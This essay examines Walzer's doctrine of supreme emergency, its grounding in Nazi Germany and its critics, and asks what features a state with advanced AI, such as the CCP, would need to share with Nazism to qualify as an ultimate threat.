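# Is an Authoritarian AI Rival Comparable to Nazi Germany? Supreme Emergency and the Chinese Communist Party

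## Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency and why it begins with Nazism

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is a danger so close and so terrible that a state may override rules it otherwise may never break. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the idea its modern form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he works mostly from historical cases and bases this doctrine on Nazi Germany. The question here is whether an authoritarian state with advanced AI, above all the People's Republic of China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), is comparable. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. The fear is that it might give such a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. Walzer's examples are bombers and armies, so anyone who applies his test to an AI rival is reconstructing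 what he might have said.

Noncombatant immunity, the rule at stake, forbids armies to attack civilians deliberately. Walzer rests the ban on human rights, which civilians keep even if their government started the war. Armies may still carry out some attacks that they know will kill civilians. For example, an air force may bomb a munitions plant knowing that people nearby will die, so long as it does not aim at them. As Alex Bellamy (2004) explains in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Walzer also requires soldiers to accept some risk to themselves in order to spare those people.

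Walzer sees four options for a state that is fighting a just war and will lose unless it breaks the rule. It can drop the rules whenever they get in the way of winning, keep them whatever happens, apply what he calls a sliding scale, on which a better cause entitles an army to break more rules, or keep the rules until a catastrophe is imminent and break them only then. He defends the last option, under the maxim "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall." He rejects the sliding scale because a good cause may add to a soldier's rights but takes nothing away from the rights of a civilian who has done no wrong. He also expects that soldiers who merely believe in their cause will use the scale to gradually weaken the rules.

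### Churchill's phrase

The term "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill, who first used it in 1939 to argue for laying mines in the waters of neutral Norway, a much smaller step than bombing cities. He was then First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the British navy. Germany depended on Swedish iron ore. In winter, when the Baltic froze, the ore went by rail to the Norwegian port of Narvik, and German ships carried it south through Norwegian territorial waters, where the British could not lawfully interfere with them. Churchill told the Cabinet that in a supreme emergency the letter of the law must not obstruct the people responsible for enforcing it. He argued that small nations must not tie Britain's hands while it was fighting for them.

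Walzer agrees with Churchill about the enemy but still thinks that mining Norwegian waters was wrong. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle. The Cabinet was seeking a quick victory, not trying to stave off defeat, and its plan would harm Norwegians who had chosen to stay out of the war. The British laid the mines on April 8, 1940, and the Germans invaded Norway the next day.

Walzer opens his chapter on supreme emergency by warning that "emergency" and "crisis" are "cant words" that politicians use to prepare people's minds for brutality. Every war is an emergency to those caught up in it. But he thinks the phrase "supreme emergency" also contains a claim, that some dangers deserve a fear beyond the ordinary fear of war, and he spends the rest of the chapter trying to say when that claim is true.

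### Two criteria, and why a state needs both

A supreme emergency requires a danger that is close (the imminence criterion) and "of an unusual and horrifying kind" (the nature criterion). Norway is a case in which a statesman could point only to the nature of the enemy. Nazi Germany was horrifying in early 1940, but Britain had other ways to fight it and did not yet face imminent disaster.

The opposite mistake is more common. Walzer observes that people at war seldom agree on how serious their danger is, so they justify extreme measures by its closeness alone. He calls this the back-to-the-wall argument. His example is Stanley Baldwin, who wrote in 1932 that no treaty against bombing would hold, because a man with his back to the wall and about to die will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer thinks Baldwin is wrong about both individuals and states. People do not always attack bystanders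 to save themselves, and others often tell them that it is their duty not to, even if they will die as a result. For a state, whether losing a war is comparable to dying depends on what the victor will do.

Walzer's list of what defeat might bring runs from a minor territorial adjustment, through a loss of face for the leaders, heavy indemnities, and political reconstruction "of this or that sort", to the surrender of national independence and finally the exile or murder of millions. In any of these cases a leader could say that the country's back was to the wall, but would mean something different each time.

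Walzer never says how grave a harm on the list must be to create a supreme emergency. The loss of a border province would not justify bombing a city, while the murder of millions is plainly the sort of thing he has in mind. The surrender of independence is harder to place. He describes the danger as "enslavement or extermination", and as a defeat likely to bring disaster to a political community, by which he means a people with a shared way of life that it expects to hand on to its children. He calls the survival *and freedom* of such communities the highest values of international society. The word "freedom" suggests that subjugation could be enough, but his distrust of wartime rhetoric suggests that he would first want to know a good deal about the subjugation. Whether the doctrine covers an AI rival that might come to dominate other countries without murdering their people depends on this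 question, which the 1977 text leaves open.

The comparison with Nazi Germany concerns the nature criterion, which is about how bad the threatened outcome would be. A reader can consider this while quite unsure how soon any state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on the pace of AI and the military balance. But a rival could meet the nature criterion without putting anyone in a supreme emergency. Walzer writes that recognizing a terrible threat "neither compels nor permits" attacks on the innocent while other means of fighting and winning remain.

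### Why the map starts with Nazism

If wartime governments always call their enemies monstrous, judging the claim requires a standard from outside the particular war. Walzer proposes to map human crises and mark off the regions of real disaster. He puts Nazism at the outer edge, where he expects his readers to be "united in fear and abhorrence". He describes it as an ultimate threat to everything decent in human life, a practice of domination so murderous, and so degrading even to those who might survive it, that no one could calculate the consequences of its final victory.

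Walzer openly assumes that Nazism qualifies as a supreme emergency. He gives no account of Nazism because he thinks the historical record makes one unnecessary, and it is hard to disagree with him about the record. But readers can all accept that Nazism qualifies without agreeing on why, and anyone who wants to compare a different enemy to it has to know which of its features made it qualify.

Walzer himself considers separately one feature of the Nazi threat, that it extended to many nations. He thinks Churchill was exactly right that a German victory would be fatal to the independence of every small country in Europe. But he also asks whether there could be a supreme emergency if only one nation faced enslavement or extermination, as if the Nazis had threatened only Britain. He is inclined to say yes, "though not without hesitation and worry", because he holds that leaders may sacrifice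 themselves to uphold the moral law but may not sacrifice their countrymen.

Walzer admits he has trouble explaining why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself when an individual under attack may not kill a bystander to save his own life. The reason cannot simply be that more lives are at stake, because then large nations would have a licence that small ones lacked, and Walzer doubts that they do. He settles on the view that people can live in a world where murderers sometimes kill individuals, but that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. A narrower threat of the same kind can therefore meet the nature criterion, even if the enemy lacks worldwide reach.

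### The bombing of German cities

Walzer applies the doctrine to the British decision to bomb German cities. In June 1940, orders to Bomber Command, the air force's bombing arm, still required crews to identify their targets and forbade indiscriminate attacks. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, new orders told crews simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942, they were to aim at built-up areas and expressly not at dockyards or aircraft factories. The raids were meant to break civilian morale, and that year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought they could leave a third of the German population homeless by 1943. Walzer writes that the whole campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and badly injured 780,000.

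Walzer quickly rejects two of the reasons that Britons gave at the time for bombing German cities. The raids were not proper reprisals, because a reprisal is meant to make the enemy stop, and Churchill said publicly that Britain sought no agreement to spare cities. They were also not a response to the wishes of the people whom the Germans had bombed. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in northern rural areas that had barely been bombed favoured reprisal raids, compared with 45 percent in central London.

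The only reason Walzer takes seriously is the military one, which rests on how limited the bombers were. They could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and that a third of those, or between a fifth and a quarter of the whole force, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A crew aiming at a factory would most likely miss it and hit whatever was around it. After the fall of France, bombers were also the only weapon Britain could use against Germany itself. As Walzer reconstructs it, the practical choice was to bomb cities or to mount no offensive.

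Walzer describes the decision as a wager in which the leader stakes a determinate crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi triumph. He will not put numbers on the probabilities, saying only that a German victory must look much more likely without the bombing than with it, and that the case for bombing grows stronger the more certain that victory looks. The leader must have studied the facts, taken the best available advice, and searched for alternatives, and his view of the danger must be neither hysterical nor self-serving.

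Once a leader accepts that an enemy's victory would be an "immeasurable" evil, hardly any finite crime committed to prevent it will look too large. The only limits left are the requirements that the threat be imminent and that the leader search for alternatives. This is a good reason to be strict about which enemies we describe this way.

Bellamy disputes Walzer's account of Britain's position in 1940. He points out that Britain was not alone, since it had considerable help from the Commonwealth, especially Australia, Canada and India, and partisans were resisting across Europe. He adds that Britain had options other than bombing cities. Walzer had already partly conceded this. He calls his picture of the decision a fantasy, though a morally important one, and says that Churchill had no right to be so sure that bombers alone could win. If Bellamy is right, the exception may not have applied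 even in the case Walzer built it for. But this objection concerns whether Britain had run out of alternatives, so a reader could accept it in full and still think that Nazism met the nature criterion.

Walzer dates the emergency loosely, from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* says he gives no date and puts the end roughly at the close of 1941. His evidence comes from Churchill, who said in July 1942 that Russia's damage to the German army and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. Walzer thinks Britain should then have gone back to bombing military targets. Instead the raids grew, and the large majority of the civilians they killed died after the emergency had ended.

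The last famous raid came at Dresden in February 1945, when the war was almost won. Walzer wrote that something like 100,000 people died there, but the City of Dresden's *Dresden historical commission publishes final report* (2015) gives up to 25,000 dead, the finding of a commission that finished its work in March 2010. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Dresden police had estimated about 25,000 dead a month after the raids, and the commission checked the registers against numerous other sources and found them plausible. Walzer's verdict does not depend on the larger number, since he held that the raid was wrong because of when it happened.

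By then the bombing's advocates had also changed their defence, saying that it would shorten the war and save lives on balance. Walzer refuses to count that as an emergency even if it was true, and he later says the same of Hiroshima. In his view, calculation may override rights to avert a defeat that would destroy a political community, but not to win sooner or with fewer losses.

### Rights that an emergency overrides and does not cancel

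Walzer holds that German civilians in 1940 kept their full rights, including immunity from attack, so a leader who bombed them had to override those rights. He asks readers to imagine that the same strategy had called for deliberately slaughtering French civilians. He thinks they would find this harder to accept because Britain was fighting on France's behalf. But French and German civilians have the same standing, so a government that has to bomb cities should admit that it is killing innocent people.

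Walzer calls leaders who deliberately kill civilians in a supreme emergency murderers, "though in a good cause". Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, in which someone does what the office requires and is still guilty of wrongdoing. Walzer finds a trace of the idea in Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from 1942. Unlike other well-known commanders, Harris received no peerage after the war. When Walzer was writing, a plaque in Westminster Abbey named the dead pilots of Fighter Command, but the bomber crews had none, though they had suffered far heavier losses. Walzer thinks the snub was cruel to the men but better than no acknowledgment at all, since Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong.

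Bellamy objects that this is unacknowledged utilitarianism and contradicts the rights on which Walzer built the rest of his theory. William Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, answers that the exception is tightly limited and fits with the value Walzer places on political community. Igor Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, would set a stricter threshold. Whoever is right, Walzer's view implies that even if someone could show that the CCP was an ultimate threat, the Chinese people it governs would keep all their rights.

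### Two later versions

Walzer returned to the subject in a lecture at the US Air Force Academy on November 21, 1988, published that year as *Emergency Ethics* and later reprinted in *Arguing About War*. There he gives a shorter definition of supreme emergency, which arises "when our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger" (quoted in a review in Dissent).

This keeps the imminence criterion and specifies the nature criterion. The danger must be to the community as a community, meaning its continuity from one generation to the next. Walzer says that to replace a political community, an enemy would have to eliminate its people or transform their way of life by coercion. The second possibility matters for any enemy less murderous than the Nazis, because it suggests that a people could suffer the ultimate loss with most of its members still alive. But Walzer also speaks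 of "physical extinction" as well as moral, and it is not clear that he would accept coerced change alone. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, treats it as still up to Walzer's readers to settle which stakes count.

The political philosopher John Rawls also accepted the exception. He said he was following Walzer, but he justified it differently. *Fifty Years after Hiroshima* (1995) argues that a democracy at war may attack civilians directly only in what Rawls calls "extreme crisis". In his view, Britain was in such a crisis from the time it stood alone until Russia had clearly beaten off the first German assault of 1941 and could fight on to the end. He allows that the crisis might have lasted until the summer of 1942, but says it certainly ended no later than Stalingrad. He holds that the exception never applied to the United States in its war against Japan.

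Rawls gives two reasons why Germany could not be allowed to win. The first is the nature and history of constitutional democracy and its place in European culture, and the second is "the peculiar evil of Nazism" and the danger it posed to civilized society. He does not list Britain's own survival as a reason. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he repeats the two reasons and adds that all well-ordered societies may invoke the exemption, by which he means liberal societies and non-liberal ones that respect human rights and do not attack their neighbours.

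Walzer and Rawls agree about 1940 but could disagree about a threat confined to one people. Walzer would probably let a small nation claim a supreme emergency if it faced extermination by a neighbour with no wider ambitions. It is unclear whether Rawls would, because he never discusses such a threat. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage and meant to use it against democracy everywhere would be closer to the danger Rawls describes, at least in scope.

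Besides scope, Rawls considers how the victor would treat the defeated. He says a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the enemy's terms were moderate, did not humiliate it, and left room for a workable political relationship afterwards. Hitler was different because he accepted no such relationship with anyone he fought. He meant to rule them by terror, and the Slavic peoples in the east were to survive, if at all, as serfs. Rawls's test therefore covers the victor's intentions as well as his reach, and a defeated democracy might still be able to live with an enemy strong enough to win everywhere.

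## What made Nazism an ultimate threat

Comparing another state with Nazi Germany requires an account of what made Nazism an ultimate threat, though Walzer thought such an account unnecessary. Most of its headings come from his short description of Nazism as a murderous and degrading ideology in a "potent" form, and another comes from Churchill's warning about the small countries of Europe. For the rest of the account, Walzer points to the historical experience of Nazi rule, which includes plans to empty and resettle much of Eastern Europe.

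These remarks suggest six features:

- an ideology that marked whole peoples for death or servitude
- plans to conquer and resettle their lands
- killing already under way
- degrading rule over the survivors
- a threat to many nations at once
- the military power to carry it out

The list is a reconstruction. Walzer never says how many of these features an enemy must share with the Nazis, or whether some matter more than others.

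### The ideology and the plans

Hitler published his aims long before he could act on them. In *Mein Kampf* (1925–26) he described Jews as parasites and wrote that Germany should take new land from Russia and the states on its borders. Because he classified people by descent, most of them could not escape persecution by falling silent or changing sides, as a government's political opponents often can. Jews could do nothing to stop being counted as Jews. Hitler offered the people he targeted no terms of surrender they could accept.

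According to a historian quoted in Weigel (1995), governments fought the First World War over their relative standing, meaning borders, colonies and military strength. Its aims were traditional, even though its methods were destructive. The Second World War was partly about "which peoples would vanish entirely", and the historian thinks the leaders on both sides recognized this from the beginning.

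The Hunger Plan is the clearest example of Nazi ideology turning into policy. Its main author was Herbert Backe, a senior official in the German food ministry. He reasoned that the south of the Soviet Union grew more food than it ate, and that the industrial regions farther north lived on the surplus. Germany could cut off the north and take the surplus for its own soldiers and civilians. *Plan is Not to Take Moscow but To Surround it and Starve* (2021), an article from the Russian media project Nuremberg.media, quotes Backe's forecast that "many tens of millions" of people would become redundant and would either die or have to go to Siberia. Historians often estimate that the plan would have starved about 30 million people.

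Backe and the other men who planned these deaths had racial motives, but they also thought they were defending their country. In *The Nazi killing mentality*, the historian Adam Tooze traces the plan to German memories of the First World War, which the Nazis saw as an attempt to annihilate Germany. They expected the West to try again to starve the country into submission, and they argued that somebody was going to starve and that this time it would not be Germans.

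Historians disagree about how many officials agreed to the plan. On May 2, 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Backe met officials from the armed forces' economic office. According to minutes later used as evidence at the Nuremberg trials, tens of millions of people would starve if Germany took the food it needed. The historian Alex Kay considers the meeting as important as the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, and he thinks the minutes prove that those present shared the intention. Arnold and Lübbers (2007) reply in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* that Backe was making demands and the group made no joint decision. In their account, Hitler gave Backe a special mission in February 1941 and made him hide the preparations even from his own minister. Hitler also denied the army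 economic control of the conquered land because he doubted that his generals would be harsh enough.

Neither side disputes that Backe worked out these ideas on Hitler's instructions. That is enough for the comparison, because judging a rival by its leaders' aims does not require showing that the whole government shares them. A few people at the top thought millions of deaths acceptable, and they had a state that would carry out much of what they wanted.

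Germany carried out only part of the plan, yet around three million of the nearly six million Soviet soldiers it captured died in captivity, many of them from hunger.

Between 1940 and 1942, planners under Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, drafted several versions of Generalplan Ost ("General Plan East"), a plan to settle Germans across Poland, the Baltic states, Belarus, Ukraine and part of Russia, and to remove most of the people who lived there. Historians know one version mainly from comments that Erhard Wetzel, an official in the ministry for the occupied east, wrote in April 1942. It called for deporting about 31 million of the region's 45 million non-German inhabitants, including at least 80 percent of the Poles, to western Siberia over about thirty years. Wetzel thought the planners had undercounted the population, and some later estimates of the plan's intended victims exceed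 60 million. The planners described the removals as resettlement, but deportation on this scale would have killed a large share of the people deported.

Most of Generalplan Ost was never carried out because Germany lost the war. The expulsions around Zamość, in eastern Poland, show what it would have looked like. Between November 1942 and March 1943, German forces drove out about 116,000 Poles, some 30,000 of them children, to make room for German settlers. They sent many of the adults to concentration camps or forced labour. In all, Germany expelled about 1.7 million Poles from their homes during the war.

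### The survivors and the neighbours

In May 1940, Himmler wrote a secret memorandum on how Germany should treat the peoples of the occupied east. Their children would have four years of school to learn to write their names, to count no higher than 500, and to regard obedience to Germans as a commandment of God. He did not think they needed to read. By then, Poles working in Germany had to wear a badge with the letter P. Walzer's word "degrading" refers to this side of Nazi rule, the life it planned for people it did not intend to kill.

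The occupation of Western Europe was much milder, except for Jews. Denmark kept its king and parliament, and a Danish government stayed in office until 1943. So when Churchill said that a German victory would be fatal to every small country in Europe, he was combining several dangers. The Danes stood to lose their independence, while the Poles stood to lose their country, their educated class and eventually most of their population. A state can threaten many nations but threaten to destroy only some of them, so someone who says that a rival endangers the whole world should specify which danger they mean.

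Without an army, a small party with the same beliefs would have been a danger to people nearby, but not an ultimate threat. In the spring and early summer of 1940, Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France, and the campaign in France took about six weeks. Military power was therefore necessary to make Nazism an ultimate threat, but on Walzer's account it was not sufficient, since many states have been strong enough to conquer others without being an ultimate threat.

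### What outsiders could know in 1940

Churchill and his colleagues had to judge the enemy in the summer of 1940, when Walzer's emergency began. Much of the evidence that now makes Nazism seem uniquely evil did not yet exist. Backe drew up the Hunger Plan in 1941. The systematic murder of Europe's Jews, which killed about six million people, began with mass shootings after the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941.

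People at the time did have Hitler's own statements. In *Mein Kampf* he had written that it would have been worth holding twelve or fifteen thousand Jews under poison gas during the First World War. In January 1939 he told the German parliament that another world war would end in "the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe." Many people abroad took such statements for bluster, which was not a foolish view based on the words alone.

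The regime's conduct made that view much harder to hold. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 stripped German Jews of citizenship and barred them from marrying other Germans. In November 1938 Nazi mobs burned synagogues across the country, and the police sent around 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. The British government published reports of torture in the camps in October 1939, soon after the war began.

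Poland was the best evidence of how Germany would treat foreigners under its power. Special police squads followed the army in September 1939 and shot teachers, priests, landowners and officials. By the end of the year, they and local militias had killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians. In November the Germans arrested more than 180 academics in Kraków and sent most of them to a concentration camp. Scholars in other countries protested, and many of the prisoners came home early in 1940. Outsiders therefore knew that Germany was attacking the educated class of a conquered nation, although they could not know how far it would go.

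In his December 1939 memorandum on Norway, Churchill wrote that defeat would bring "an age of barbaric violence", which Primoratz takes to cover the extermination of some peoples and something like the enslavement of others. Walzer writes on behalf of those who "believed at the time and still believe" that Nazism was an ultimate threat. People who believed this in 1940 were predicting from the regime's ideology and early conduct, whereas Walzer, writing in 1977, could consult the record of what the regime had done.

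This helps anyone who wants to judge a rival before it acts. If only completed genocide could show that an enemy met the nature criterion, no one could have judged in 1940 that Germany met it, and the doctrine would have been useless in the case Walzer wrote it for. Waiting for proof would also mean waiting until many of the victims were dead.

But strong evidence supported the forecast of 1940. Hitler had named the peoples he meant to attack, his government had persecuted the Jews for seven years, and when he conquered Poland, his forces behaved much as *Mein Kampf* suggested they would. Together, these facts are much stronger evidence than an unpleasant ideology. If a state has not conquered anyone, there is no evidence like that from Poland, so a critic would have to look instead at how it treats the peoples already under its rule.

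Hindsight also makes the forecast look more reliable. People remember it because it came true, but wartime governments have said similar things about many enemies, which is why Walzer recommends "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric." Judging how reliable such predictions are would require counting the false alarms as well.

The secret documents of the time would not have settled the matter. Arnold and Lübbers cite a record from January 1940 that would have confirmed Churchill's fears. According to it, Hitler had first meant to impoverish Poland completely and turn it into a heap of rubble. But in his memorandum of May 1940, Himmler rejected the physical extermination of a people as un-German and impossible. An analyst who read that memorandum in 1940 might have concluded that Germany would stop short of genocide, yet by the end of 1941 Himmler's men were gassing Jews at Chełmno, in occupied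 Poland. The leaders' aims seem to have grown more extreme as the war went on and gave them more opportunities.

No powerful state's present restraint guarantees its future conduct, so the lack of such a guarantee does not show that a particular rival resembles Nazi Germany. A critic who makes that comparison still needs evidence about the rival's own aims and behaviour.

### Three readings of the example

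How closely a rival has to match the list depends on why Walzer used Nazism as his example. He can be read in three ways.

On the uniqueness reading, only Nazism counts as an ultimate threat. Walzer places it at "the outer limits of exigency" and calls it evil objectified in the world. The only deliberate attack on civilians his chapter defends is the bombing of German cities. This reading is attractive in practice because no later leader could invoke the exception. But it fits badly with Walzer's stated aim of finding a touchstone for judging other claims of extremity, since a standard that only one enemy could ever meet would be of little use for that.

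The resemblance reading treats Nazism as a model that other threats may come close to. Its best support is Walzer's case of a "Nazi-like danger" aimed at Britain alone, which he thinks would have similar moral consequences because it is "of the same kind". The case changes only the number of nations under threat. If he is right, Nazism was worse because it threatened many nations at once, but that isn't why it was an ultimate threat.

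Walzer's hesitation over this case seems to be about what a threatened nation may do, not how terrible the threat is. A reader could share that hesitation and still agree that exterminating one people is as horrifying in kind as exterminating several.

Walzer never repeats the experiment with the other features. He does not imagine an enemy that would enslave a people without killing them, or one that would destroy a people's way of life for the sake of order, without any theory of race. The hardest of these cases for a comparison with the CCP is subjugation without killing. Walzer doesn't say whether that would be enough to make an enemy an ultimate threat, so any answer extends his argument.

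On the threshold reading, Nazism illustrates a harm that can be defined without mentioning Nazis. Neither Walzer's phrase "enslavement or extermination" nor his later definition in *Emergency Ethics* refers to a particular enemy. On this reading, the six features are mostly evidence of whether the harm will happen, so a rival that lacked several of them could still be an ultimate threat if it would inflict the same harm on a people in some other way.

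The resemblance and threshold readings agree about any enemy that plans to enslave or exterminate a people in roughly the way the Nazis did, but they differ over an enemy that would cause a comparable disaster by different means or from different motives. The text allows either reading. However, "of the same kind" and "enslavement or extermination" appear a few sentences apart, and the simplest way to combine them is to take the second phrase as a description of the kind. That favours the threshold reading, as long as the threshold stays close to enslavement or extermination.

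### Primoratz's narrower threshold

Primoratz thinks Walzer's threshold is too vague. He finds four standards in Walzer's writing: a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism in which many peoples face extermination or enslavement, the same fate for a single people, and a threat to the survival and freedom of a political community.

He discards the most dramatic of these, a threat to morality itself, because he cannot make sense of it. Even in Nazi and Soviet camps, he notes, inmates and guards went on thinking about right and wrong. He also discards the threat to a community's "survival and freedom". If the phrase means extermination or enslavement, it adds nothing. If it means the loss of a state's political independence, he thinks that is deplorable but not close to enough to justify the mass killing of civilians.

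That leaves extermination and enslavement, and Primoratz thinks these differ too. "Enslavement" might mean ancient slavery, what the Nazis intended for the peoples of Eastern Europe, or the lesser oppression that Cold War speakers meant by "enslaved nations". Most people would prefer any of these to extermination. Extermination is also irreversible, while people who are enslaved can still hope to be freed.

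Primoratz's own standard, "moral disaster", covers only exterminating a people or violently removing it from its land (ethnic cleansing). He includes removal because a people needs a homeland to carry on its way of life, and he finds it strange that Walzer never mentions it. Generalplan Ost would meet this standard even if every deportee had reached Siberia alive. Himmler's plans for Polish schools would not meet it on their own, and neither would a rival that meant to dominate other countries while leaving their people alive and at home. But Primoratz's reason for leaving out enslavement depends on the hope that tyrannies end, so it would be weaker against a tyranny that could make itself permanent.

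Primoratz also asks who can be the victim. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady had objected that Walzer gives states a licence he denies to everyone else. Primoratz agrees that a stateless people facing the same disaster should have the same claim, so he refers to peoples rather than to political communities, as Walzer does. On this view, a threat to a government's power or a country's international rank is not a moral disaster.

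Stephen Nathanson, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, objects that a narrow threshold would exclude even Britain in 1940, because Britain did not itself face extermination or enslavement. The historical record partly supports him. In September 1940 the German army planned a brutal deportation of able-bodied British men between 17 and 45 to the Continent, but Germany had no equivalent of Generalplan Ost for Britain. Primoratz accepts the point and says "so much the worse" for Walzer's illustration. Rawls's argument suggests another possible reply, that Britain was also fighting for other peoples, some of whom did face extermination.

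Nathanson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people in any frightening situation tend to think it is a supreme emergency. He notes that many Americans would have found the phrase apt after September 11, and that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw Western culture as an ultimate threat to everything decent. He concludes that noncombatant immunity should have no exceptions. Primoratz replies that any rule can be misapplied, and that the risk of others abusing the exception would give a people about to be exterminated no reason to accept its fate. His reply works best for the short list he defends, because Nathanson's objection becomes stronger as a threshold includes more kinds of harm.

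### Whether an emergency needs an evil enemy

The philosopher Per Sandin asks whether a supreme emergency can exist without an enemy. He imagines poor farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks. A deadly new strain of flu is emerging among them, but they know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. They have done nothing wrong and intend no harm. Yet other communities face near-eradication unless somebody isolates the farmers or forces them to take drugs that sometimes kill.

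Sandin argues that a version of Walzer's doctrine would seem to apply to natural threats too. If a community's deepest values depend on its survival, a plague or an asteroid can threaten them just as an army can. He does not recommend applying the doctrine this way, because he doubts that it is defensible. Communities disappear and ways of life change without morality ending. The doctrine might also favour saving one small community by means that killed far more people elsewhere, so long as the deaths were spread thinly enough that no other community died out.

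If Sandin is right about the scope of the doctrine, an enemy's wickedness is a reason to expect the disaster, but not part of what makes the situation an emergency. Whether the CCP resembles the Nazis would then matter only as far as it helped predict what the CCP would do with overwhelming power. Walzer comes close to this view when he says, in discussing nuclear weapons, that the case for deterrence does not depend on thinking Stalinism a great evil.

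Still, most of what Walzer writes about Nazism concerns what people do to one another. The world he calls unbearable is one in which entire peoples are enslaved or massacred, and a virus cannot enslave or massacre anyone. A reader may therefore accept the threshold reading and still hold that the harm must come from someone who intends to dominate or destroy.

Lund defends Walzer partly by citing Walzer's doubt that abstract philosophy can answer pressing political questions and his view that morality has more than one foundation. Those commitments give Walzer good reason to start with a case that nearly everyone accepts and reason outward from it, which may be why he never gives an exact threshold. Without one, anyone who applies his method to a new enemy has to examine the features one by one, and should also ask how much of the evidence about Nazism was available before the worst had happened.

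| Feature | Nazi Germany | What outsiders could see by the end of 1940 | Rival with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology marking whole peoples for death or servitude | Jews, Slavs and others ranked by descent | Hitler's book and speeches; the Nuremberg Laws | |
| Plans to conquer and resettle | Hunger Plan; Generalplan Ost | Hitler's published demand for land in the east; expulsions from western Poland | |
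| Killing under way | About six million Jews; around three million Soviet prisoners; many others | Shootings of Polish civilians; deaths in the camps | |
| Degrading rule over survivors | Forced labour; minimal schooling for Slavs | Badges for Polish workers; ghettos; arrests of academics | |
| Threat to many nations | Most of Europe, with the worst treatment in the east | Occupation from Poland to the Atlantic | |
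| Military power | Conquest of most of the Continent | Defeat of France in about six weeks | |

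## How the doctrine judged other enemies: imperial Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and Iraq

Twentieth-century leaders called many enemies besides Nazi Germany a threat to civilization. Walzer considers several of them and ranks them all below Nazism. He ranks some lower because their aims were too limited, and others because they were capable of terrible things but were not doing them when their opponents made the claim.

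### Belgium in 1914

On August 4, 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his parliament that German troops had already entered neutral Belgium. He admitted that this broke international law, but said that Germany was in a state of necessity and that "necessity knows no law". France stood ready to invade, he said, and could wait, but Germany could not. He promised to right the wrong once Germany had reached its military aims. He said that a country under such a threat and fighting for its "highest possession" could think only about how to hack its way through.

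Walzer thinks the invasion of Belgium was a crime but credits Bethmann Hollweg's speech for its honesty. Bethmann Hollweg did not pretend that Belgium had taken sides or that France had already crossed its border. He accepted that the Belgians had a right to stay out of the war and claimed that Germany had to override it, which is how a leader in a real supreme emergency ought to argue. But his plea succeeds only if the attack was necessary for winning and winning was itself necessary.

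The claim about strategy fails because Germany had other ways to defend itself. Its generals had long seen Belgium as the best route to a quick victory over France, before Russia could fight at full strength in the east. A French advance along the lower Rhine could have outflanked the German army only if that army had gathered farther north, on the Belgian frontier, to attack. So the danger the chancellor described came largely from the plan he was defending. The invasion offered better odds and fewer German deaths, but Walzer does not count either as necessity.

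The moral claim fails too. Walzer does not know what Bethmann Hollweg meant by Germany's highest possession, but guesses he meant honour or military glory, which a nation is free to pursue or not. He says we would think victory morally necessary only if Germany's independence or the lives of its people were at stake, but the actual stakes were Alsace-Lorraine, some African colonies "and so on".

The imminence and nature criteria come from this two-level test. Walzer's later chapter leaves open whether losing independence would be enough for a supreme emergency. Here he mentions independence alongside the lives of the people, which hints that a threat to either might be enough. But he is stating a minimum that Germany failed to meet, and he never says that meeting it would always permit a state to kill civilians deliberately.

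The same war also produced an exaggerated claim about Germany. President Woodrow Wilson took the United States into the war in 1917, arguing that neutrality was no longer possible when the peace and freedom of the world were at stake. Even if Germany was the aggressor, Walzer finds it very strange in retrospect that anyone saw a universal threat in any conceivable outcome of that war, or a greater threat than the actual outcome posed.

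German soldiers did commit atrocities in Belgium, killing more than 5,000 civilians in the first months of the First World War. Allied propagandists also made up atrocity stories. After writers exposed these inventions in the postwar years, many people in Britain and America were slower to believe reports about the Nazis, a much worse enemy.

In the preface to the 2006 edition of his book, Walzer says that a negotiated peace with the Kaiser might have been morally imaginable, whereas one with Hitler was not. Rawls similarly asks whether the defeated could live with the victor afterwards. Asking whether a negotiated peace is morally imaginable is more practical than asking how evil an enemy is, because it focuses on the terms the enemy would offer and keep.

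### The race against a German bomb

Two physical chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, did the experiments that led to the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. Allied scientists had good reasons to worry that Germany was ahead, as an article in The New York Review of Books explains. Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè, who had all left Europe for the United States, were among the most worried. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought the Germans might be up to two years ahead. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge him to act.

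In August 1945 the critic Dwight Macdonald asked why the scientists had accepted the assignment to build the atomic bomb, and answered that they thought of themselves only as technicians. Walzer replies that nobody assigned them the work. They sought it out because many were refugees and knew what a Nazi victory would mean. He treats them as facing a supreme emergency of their own.

In a footnote, Walzer cites C. P. Snow's novel *The New Men*, in which atomic scientists argue about whether anyone should ever use the bomb. A few say never. Most say no unless it is the only way to avoid losing the war against Hitler, and Walzer says this is the view he has been defending. Their exception depends on both who the enemy is and whether the war is being lost.

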